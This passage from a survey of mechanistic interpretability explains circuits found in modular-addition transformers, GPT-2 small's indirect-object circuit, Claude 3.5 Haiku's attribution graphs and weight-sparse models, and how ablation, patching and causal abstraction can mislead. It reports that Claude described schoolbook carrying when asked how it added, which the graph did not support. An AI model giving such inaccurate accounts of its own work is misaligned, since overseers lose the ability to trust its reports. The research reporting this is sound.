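Three researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay, according to Newsroom America's summary of the MIT Technology Review coverage. Potts called it little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought it gave the public an unrealistic picture of how much researchers understand. Tigges and colleagues published their tests about three weeks later, so Potts's complaint that the essay was little more than a hunch is weaker now. His other complaint and Nanda's depend on what one hopes to get from readable neurons.

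If a legible neuron is one whose strong activations fit a short description, Cammarata is probably right about most neurons in the models his group has examined. This definition is close to Lipton's decomposability, where each part of a model has an intuitive explanation. Legible neurons would improve on sparse autoencoders in one respect, because neurons belong to the model and don't change with the number of features an autoencoder is given or the random start of its training. Some people might also settle for useful descriptions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do.

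Inneratom's results matter more if legibility means that a person can follow the whole computation, which Lipton called simulatability. Even if all 286,000 neuron labels were perfect, reading them at one second each would take more than three days for a single token. testingthewaters also requires a description to keep working on strange inputs, and Goodfire's published tests on ordinary text don't show whether it does.

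Potts and Nanda are right only if legibility means something closer to Creel's functional transparency, which is knowing the algorithm the system carries out. Having readable parts doesn't guarantee that knowledge. Every transistor in Jonas and Kording's 6502 chip was a switch whose job an engineer could describe in a sentence, but their analyses still missed the chip's overall design, which comes from how the switches work together.

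## Mechanisms that have been worked out

Researchers most fully understand how a network's parts work together when the network is very small, and the standard example is a network that can only add.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to do addition modulo 113, in which the count starts again at 0 after 112. People add hours in a similar way, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all of the others right.

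From the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network puts the numbers on a circle and turns addition into rotation. For a modulus P, let w = 2πk/P, where the whole number k is the frequency. At frequency 1 the numbers from 0 to P − 1 sit in order around the circle. At frequency 2 each step is twice as long, so the numbers go round twice. The algorithm has three steps:

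1. The embedding, which is the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into
   - cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score
   - cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

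The third step is only a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are the same for every input, so the network can store them as weights. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, so the c that equals a + b modulo P gets the highest score.

Take 3 + 6 modulo 7. At frequency 1 each step around the circle is about 51.4 degrees, and the calculation is:

- 3 becomes (−0.90, 0.43)
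- 6 becomes (0.62, −0.78)
- cos(9w) = (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) ≈ −0.22
- sin(9w) = (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) ≈ 0.97

The point (−0.22, 0.97) is where 2 sits on the circle, and 9 is indeed 2 modulo 7. The scores for all seven possible answers are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
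| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but adding a second widens that answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at the other. Extra frequencies matter more in the network Nanda and colleagues studied than in this example, because the network works modulo 113, where a single frequency would put the right answer only about 0.0015 ahead of the next best. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

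A weighted sum of cosines at these five frequencies accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores seriously hurt the network's performance, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%.

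The account also explained grokking, in which networks like this one first memorise their training examples and fail on new pairs, then suddenly start getting new pairs right. In this network, the jump came after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to look for, so they could see the adding circuit form gradually between about passes 1,400 and 9,400, when the network's answers to new pairs still showed little sign of it.

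### The clock and the pizza

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a very similar network can add in another way. They trained networks to add modulo 59, and called the method above the clock. Its second step multiplies numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b. Attention can do this because a head multiplies the values it reads by shares that also depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues removed that ability from some networks by fixing the shares in advance. These networks still learned to add perfectly, using a method the researchers called the pizza.

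A pizza network starts with the same circle but takes the average of the two points, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The first factor only moves the average towards or away from the centre, or to the opposite side. All pairs with the same sum modulo P therefore have averages on one line through the centre, and the network has to find out which line, or which slice of the pizza, the average falls in. For this it needs absolute values instead of products, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. A pair of ReLUs can produce an absolute value, as in network A. The resulting score is

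|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor weakens the method when a and b lie almost opposite each other, because their average is then close to the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. For 3 + 6 modulo 7 at frequency 1, the factor is 0.22, so the right answer scores 0.22 and its nearest rivals 0.14. At frequency 2 the factor is 0.90, so a network with several circles can make up for the sums that one circle handles poorly. When Zhong and colleagues cut one pizza network down to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

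As with networks A and B, the answers alone weren't enough to tell the two methods apart, but the pizza and clock formulas predict different scores. With the circles isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

Many networks used neither method. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, put the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues left the others mostly unexplained.

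Even the explained networks had a gap in the middle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, pointed out that earlier researchers had described what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, but not how its neurons turn one into the other. For pizza networks they found that the neurons approximate an integral, much as a student estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles:

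∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, at its own value of φ. The pattern held in another 150 transformers, and it let Yip and colleagues prove limits on the layer's error without trying every input.

The clock explanation is now disputed. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all these networks use one general strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the only one in every group.

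Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), who include much of the same team, then downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They report in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the inputs to the MLP neurons form nearly the same flat disc in both, the shape expected of a pizza network. They conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

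If they are right, Nanda's account of the circles, the key frequencies and the final scores still holds, but its description of how the network gets from the circles to the scores needs correcting. Zhong and colleagues measured real differences between their networks, for instance in how symmetrically each treats the two inputs, so the disagreement is partly about how different two procedures must be to count as two algorithms. Researchers still disagreed about the middle step of a one-layer network almost three years after its mechanism seemed settled.

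### Finding the indirect object

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early account of a circuit in a real language model. It explains much of how GPT-2 small correctly completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Roughly, the model finds the names, rules out the one that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains.

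To find the parts, Wang and colleagues took what one attention head sends to a chosen later part of the model and replaced it with what the head would have sent if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. If this made the model less sure of "Mary", the connection mattered. They started at the output and worked backwards, and ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class of head | Position where it acts | What it does |
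|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | copies information about the word before it, "John" |
| Duplicate token | second "John" | attends to the first "John" and marks the name as a repeat |
| Induction | second "John" | uses the information at "went" to mark the same repeat |
| S-inhibition | "to" | picks up that mark and turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | "to" | attends to "Mary" and raises its score |
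| Negative name mover | "to" | lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | "to" | copies the name if the ordinary name movers are off |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. These heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John" in the sentence and, to a lesser extent, the name itself, so the model is using something like a pointer. When Wang and colleagues changed the position information in the earlier heads to be false, the effect was at least 88% as large as when they disrupted the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the name but keeping the position had less than 8% of the effect.

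GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a logit 3.56 higher than "John" on average, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable. With every attention head outside the circuit frozen at its average output, the difference was about 3.1, or 87% of the original. This result covers only sentences from 15 templates, and it can't be credited to the circuit's 26 heads alone, because Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers running. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task, and the team didn't know what the MLPs contributed.

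Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they switched off all three name movers, but the difference in logits fell by only 5% because eight backup heads took over the copying. They suspected that this came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. They did not know why the model has heads that lower the right answer's logit, but suggested that these heads may reduce the penalty for wrong answers by making the model less confident.

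Knowing the circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause an error. When they added the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. They admit that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit.

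The circuit is now mostly a benchmark for other methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task to study GPT-2 small's wrong answers, which occurred on about a fifth of the paper's prompts. The circuit is also well known enough that newer language models can describe it, though not always correctly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a GPT-5 answer that lists the main classes of heads but credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and Berkeley. The answer also describes the S-inhibition heads as lowering John's score directly, whereas Wang and colleagues found that they act by changing where the name movers attend.

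### Tracing single answers in Claude

An attention head is a large part of a model and may do several unrelated jobs. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing smaller parts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, which builds an easier-to-read stand-in for the model and then draws a graph of how the stand-in reaches a particular answer.

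The stand-in replaces all the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features there have the activations

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ x_ℓ),

where JumpReLU keeps numbers above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. An ordinary transcoder imitates one layer, but here each feature can contribute to the imitation of its own layer and of every later one, so the imitated output of layer ℓ is

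ŷ_ℓ = D₁ a₁ + D₂ a₂ + … + D_ℓ a_ℓ,

with a separate table of weights D for each pair of layers. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features in total.

The stand-in often differs from the model it imitates. Ameisen and colleagues tested the largest stand-in they had built for a smaller, 18-layer model, on text where that model's first choice was correct but not very confident. The stand-in had the same first choice 50% of the time. To explain one answer, they therefore correct the stand-in for that prompt alone. They add an error term to each layer to make up for whatever the stand-in got wrong there, which remains unexplained, and they fix the attention shares at their values from the original run. The corrected stand-in then gives exactly the same output as Claude, but this isn't evidence that it works the same way, because the correction guarantees the match.

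With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between them. For example, a feature with activation 3 and a weight of 0.5 into another adds 1.5 to the other's input. An attribution graph shows features as points and these effects as arrows, and it can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Keeping only the most influential parts typically removes nine-tenths of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows may still remain, so researchers group the features by hand under labels such as "Texas".

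#### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study Haiku. Its first example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku could do this by recalling a memorised connection between Dallas and Austin, or by first identifying the state. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features for saying the name of a capital. Together these lead to "Austin". A shortcut also bypasses the Texas step, so the model seems to do both.

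Because the graph describes the stand-in, Lindsey and colleagues tested its accuracy on Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features found in a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the Texas step affects the answer, since the swap should not change the answer to Sacramento in a model that relied only on the shortcut.

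#### How Claude adds

Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two main paths. One estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives something near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. This second path is another case of modular addition, here modulo 10. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The step from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to "the sum ends in 5" goes through a feature that acts like one entry in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs something like it. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a sum of one number that depends on a and another that depends on b. If f(a, b) is that input, then

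f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

A feature that detected every pair of numbers that sums to 5 would need large values on the left. At least one value on the right would then also be large, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. A single layer of features therefore can't compute the exact sum directly from the two numbers.

Interventions mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit, while the tens digit stayed the same. But suppressing the features for "ends in 9" made it answer 91, when by the same reasoning it should have been 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

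When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of this method in the graph, so relying on the model's explanation would have given the wrong mechanism. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating human explanations, and separately learned to add.

The addition-table feature was also active in unexpected contexts, including a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal's first volume ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature found in the graph for 36 + 59 is therefore one that the model uses for addition more generally.

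#### How often it works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In one example, the model Haiku activates features for "rabbit" at the end of a line of verse, then writes a second line ending with that word. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the model hadn't planned or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

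Holding the attention shares fixed also means that the graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why a head attended there. It would miss the central step of the indirect-object circuit, where the S-inhibition heads make the name movers attend less to "John". Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* includes a July 2025 method for adding explanations of attention to the graphs, as well as a study of transcoders that imitate a layer's output but compute it by a different mechanism.

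### Training a model to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make circuits simpler by training small language models on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left. Each neuron in such a model has few connections, so a researcher can trace them all.

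Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do the task when every other part was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit made the model do badly on the task.

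The complete circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. It works like this:

1. At the opening mark, one neuron in the first MLP layer detects that there is a quotation mark. A second neuron gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
2. Where the text should end, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies over the second neuron's output.
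3. The sign of that number determines which mark the model writes.

This is closer to a full mechanistic account than anything in the Haiku graphs, because it has no error term, it includes the attention step, and its connections are the model's own weights.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold were 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, so the model would correctly close both. If the same list grew to 20 tokens, the average would fall to 0.1, and the model would close only one. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long lists would cause this kind of mistake. Long lists also caused it in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models count brackets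 in a similar way. This prediction is more impressive than Wang's extra "Mary", which was also predicted from a circuit, because few people would have thought of it without knowing about the averaging.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. In a model of fixed size, reducing the number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models improve both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Harder tasks gave messier circuits, and a researcher needed about a day to explain each of the three simplest-looking circuits.

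Researchers might be able to use sparse models to study ordinary models indirectly. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small networks that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to write the other mark. A second test, on when to write a colon, had a weaker effect, and they call these results preliminary.

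Later work has studied single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. Explaining a weight goes further than explaining a circuit for one task, because the same weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each.

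### A workspace inside Claude

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers described Claude at a much higher level than a circuit. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) starts from global workspace theory, which holds that most of what the brain does is unconscious, but a small part becomes available to many processes at once, so that a person can report it and reason with it. For example, while a person reads a sentence, their brain also adjusts their posture without their noticing (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026).

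*A global workspace in language models* reports that Claude has a small set of activation patterns with a similar role, called the J-space, and that each pattern corresponds to one word and can be active without the model writing that word. The J stands for Jacobian, a table of slopes that shows how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. For network A's two hidden units at the input (5, 3), the Jacobian has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). The second row is all zeros because small changes to the input affect only the first unit.

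The patterns in Claude's J-space are weaker than many others in the model, but changing them changes its answers. Once the pattern for "France" is active, Claude can use it to give the country's capital, currency or continent. Most of what Claude does doesn't involve the J-space. When researchers blocked it, Claude still wrote fluently and could recall simple facts, but it could no longer do more complicated reasoning.

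The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache wrote a commentary at the time of publication, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They see several close similarities to the workspace in the human brain, but also discuss the limits of the comparison and propose further tests. The commentary isn't a completely independent review, because they had exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the Anthropic researchers, who changed the report partly in response.

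The J-space result covers more of Claude's behaviour than any single attribution graph, but it gives less detail about how the model reaches an answer. It identifies a set of patterns and shows by intervention what the model can't do without them. By philosophers' standards, this is a sketch of a mechanism. To explain why the model answered "euro" to a question about France, someone would still have to find which features activated the "France" pattern and how later layers used that pattern to produce "euro".

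## How a mechanistic account is tested, and how it can mislead

Researchers usually test a mechanistic account by changing a number inside the network, letting the rest of the network run, and checking whether the output changes as the account predicts. The evidence for the "Texas" step in Claude and for the heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit came from tests of this kind. But several incompatible accounts of one network can pass the same test, and even a network with random weights can do well on some of these tests.

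### Ablation and activation patching

In an ablation, a researcher replaces a component's activation with a value that doesn't depend on the current input and runs the rest of the network as usual. If the output hardly changes, the network probably didn't need that component's information. Researchers commonly choose the replacement in one of three ways.

Zero ablation sets a component's activation to zero, a value it may never have in normal use. Suppose we add a unit to network A that always has an activation of 10, and subtract 10 from the output to compensate. The unit carries no information about the input, but setting it to zero changes the output on (5, 3) from 2 to −8, so the unit would look essential.

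Mean ablation replaces the component's activation with its average over many inputs, so it would correctly show that this constant unit doesn't matter. But an average can be an unusual value too. If a unit is 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the rest, its average of 5 never occurs.

Resampling ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input, usually a random one. The network does produce this value, but perhaps never together with the other activations. For example, no input to network A makes h1 and h2 both positive, but putting h2 = 4 from (3, 7) into a run on (5, 3) gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 4.

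Activation patching also borrows an activation from another input, but here the researcher chooses the input on purpose:

1. Run the network on a source input and record one component's activation.
2. Run the network on a base input, replacing that component's activation with the recorded one.
3. Compare the result with the ordinary output for the base input.

Patching can distinguish networks A and B even though they always give the same output. Both contain the unit h = ReLU(a − b). Network A adds h to ReLU(b − a), while network B doubles h and subtracts a − b. The table shows what happens when we replace h on the base input (5, 3).

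| Replacement for h | New value of h | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Average over (5, 3), (3, 7) and (9, 4) | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Patch from (3, 7) | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Patch from (9, 4) | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Patching every component of a large model takes a long time, so researchers often use attribution methods, which estimate the effects from gradients. In network B, the slope of the output with respect to h is 2, so lowering h by 2 should lower the output by 4, from 2 to −2. This estimate is exact because the output is linear in h, but in a deep network it is only approximate.

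### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their indirect-object circuit by three criteria. F(M) is the model's score on a task, and F(C) is its score after ablating everything outside the circuit C. M∖K and C∖K are the model and the circuit with a set of parts K ablated.

- Faithfulness: F(C) ≈ F(M).
- Completeness: F(C∖K) ≈ F(M∖K) for every set K of the circuit's parts.
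- Minimality: for every part of C, there is some K for which removing that part from C∖K changes the score a lot.

Faithfulness here is behavioural, meaning it compares only outputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example of why that isn't enough. An input X is 0 or 1, two units U and V each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The circuit {U} is faithful, because the output still equals X when V is set to zero. But {V} and {U, V} are also faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {U, V}, but {U} and {V} are interchangeable, so no preference for simplicity can decide between them. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because either pathway is sufficient on its own.

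Completeness does settle it. Ablating U leaves the full model's output equal to X because of V, but makes the circuit {U} always output 0. Only {U, V} passes, and it meets Wang's version of minimality because U makes a difference once V is off. A patch also settles it, because setting U to 1 when X is 0 makes the model output 1, whereas the circuit {V} would still output 0.

Real models have this kind of redundancy, such as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. A full check of completeness has to cover every subset of a circuit's parts. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so in practice researchers check only some of them.

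Others use "minimal" to mean that a circuit has no parts to spare, which can itself mean several things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four versions, using an example with six parts. The network combines the parts with XOR, an operation on bits that gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, so that any bit combined with itself gives 0. From the inputs x₁ and x₂, the parts compute:

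- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = 0

The matching pairs cancel, so the output is always x₂. Each circuit in the table also outputs x₂.

| Version | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular part breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any set of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
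| Cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit works | v₁ |

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ is locally minimal even though v₂ and v₃ do nothing useful, because they cancel each other and removing only one leaves the other's effect in place. The subset-minimal circuit has no such useless components, but it suggests a different mechanism from v₁. It recovers x₂ by combining x₁ with x₁ XOR x₂, whereas v₁ copies x₂.

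Circuits that meet a stronger definition of minimality also take more work to find. The number of checks grows with the logarithm of the number of components for a quasi-minimal circuit, but can grow with the square for a locally minimal one. With 10,000 components, that is roughly 14 checks for a quasi-minimal circuit and 100 million for a locally minimal one.

### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

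A circuit shows which parts matter, but an account also has to describe what they do. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed causal abstraction to test such descriptions, building on earlier work on causal models. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can translate the network's states into the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*).

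The usual test is an interchange intervention, which patches the network and the algorithm in parallel. A researcher runs both on a source input, copies the value of one variable from each into its run on a base input, and checks whether the two outputs agree. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which they agree.

Suppose the proposed algorithm computes P = max(a − b, 0) and Q = max(b − a, 0), and outputs P + Q. We match P to the unit h in each network. With (5, 3) as the base and (3, 7) as the source, P takes its source value of 0 and Q stays at 0, so the output should be 0. Network A passes, but network B gives −2. Network A would pass on every pair of inputs, for an accuracy of 100%. Network B passes only if h has the same value on both inputs. If we draw a and b at random, this happens in about a quarter of cases, when b is larger than a in both inputs and h is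 therefore zero for both.

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, instead makes swaps that should have no effect if the researcher's hypothesis is correct. The hypothesis must specify which inputs are equivalent for each component. The researcher then replaces each component's activation with its value on a random equivalent input and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

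One hypothesis about network A is that h1 depends only on a − b. If so, we can swap h1 in a run on (5, 3) for its value from (9, 7). Both values are 2, so the output stays the same. A cruder hypothesis is that h1 depends only on whether a is larger than b. This would also permit a swap with (9, 4), but that swap changes the output to 5, so the hypothesis fails. A hypothesis that permits no swaps can't fail, however little it explains, so a good scrubbing score is impressive only if the hypothesis permitted many swaps.

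### Many explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit a network small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then looked for explanations in two ways.

In the first search, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with all the other neurons and connections removed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. A circuit can have many interpretations, because they depend on which activations count as "true". If a neuron adds two bits, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. With a cut-off at 0.5 the neuron is an OR gate, and with a cut-off at 1.5 it is an AND gate. They accepted any interpretation that stayed consistent with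 the network's calculations from layer to layer. This gave 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for computing XOR and searching for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms achieved an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

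Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. They also trained a much larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

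These totals probably exaggerate the number of distinct mechanisms. Adding a useless connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit, and the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. Requiring completeness would probably rule out many of the 85 circuits, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers should have to justify what a circuit leaves out. The two algorithms that both scored 100% are harder to dismiss, because interchange interventions were supposed to determine which algorithm a network uses.

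Language models might be less ambiguous because they learn a huge number of tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the networks had fewer explanations for each gate, at least up to four gates. The researchers accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

Another reply is that we don't need a unique explanation. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. If two accounts of a model are equally good for predicting and controlling it, perhaps it doesn't matter which is true. This seems right for someone who only wants to steer the model on familiar inputs, but it is less reassuring for a safety auditor, because two accounts that give the same predictions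 on every input tried so far may differ on the next one.

### Matching an algorithm to almost any network

In the test of networks A and B, the variable P had to match a single unit. Researchers often let a variable match a combination of activations instead, because networks may represent features as directions across many neurons. This extra freedom can reverse the result for network B.

Let d = b − a be the contribution of network B's direct path, so that the network's output is 2h + d. Define P as h and Q as h + d. On (5, 3), h is 2 and d is −2, so P is 2 and Q is 0. On (3, 7), P is 0 and Q is 4. These values match the algorithm's, and P + Q equals 2h + d. To bring in P = 0 from (3, 7) while keeping Q = 0, we have to set both h and d to zero. The output is then 0, as the algorithm requires. With these definitions, network B passes every interchange intervention.

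The earlier patch gave −2 because it changed h and left d alone, which in the new terms changes both P and Q. So whether the two networks use the same algorithm depends partly on which combinations of activations we count as a part. The disagreement over the clock and pizza networks is partly about this too.

Sutter and colleagues proved how far this freedom goes. If there are no limits on how we translate activations into variables, then under five assumptions we can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. The assumptions are that:

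- the possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are;
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
- at every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network performs the task correctly.

Under the first two assumptions, the activations at any layer identify the input. A flexible enough translation can therefore recover the input, compute the algorithm's variables from it, and, after a swap, choose whichever activations lead to the required output. In effect, the translation computes the algorithm, and the network only has to preserve the information.

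Sutter and colleagues then trained such translations. One experiment used the indirect-object task and models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 31 million to 410 million weights. The proposed algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB ("Mary and John … Mary gave it to") or ABBA ("Mary and John … John gave it to") and picks the name that wasn't repeated. With a non-linear translation, the algorithm perfectly matched models with random weights at every size, even though these models couldn't do the task. It could also be matched to the two smallest Pythia models after training, which still couldn't do the task.

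The translation may just have memorised its training examples. Its accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested it on sentences with names it hadn't been trained on, so testing on new names is a useful safeguard. In another experiment, the trained translations never exceeded about 50% accuracy for one of the three algorithms the researchers tried. Even a translation that exists in theory can therefore be hard to find.

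A second safeguard is to allow only linear translations. As the largest Pythia model learned the task, the accuracy of a linear translation rose roughly in step with the model's performance, which suggests that the translation was picking up something the model had learned. The linear translations in these experiments could only rotate or reflect the activations. Under that restriction, network B would fail again, because the directions that give P and Q aren't at right angles. But the restriction needs a justification, and Sutter and colleagues admit that they have no formal one, though they find the restriction intuitively appealing. Other researchers have found features that models don't seem to represent linearly.

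### Readable features from random weights

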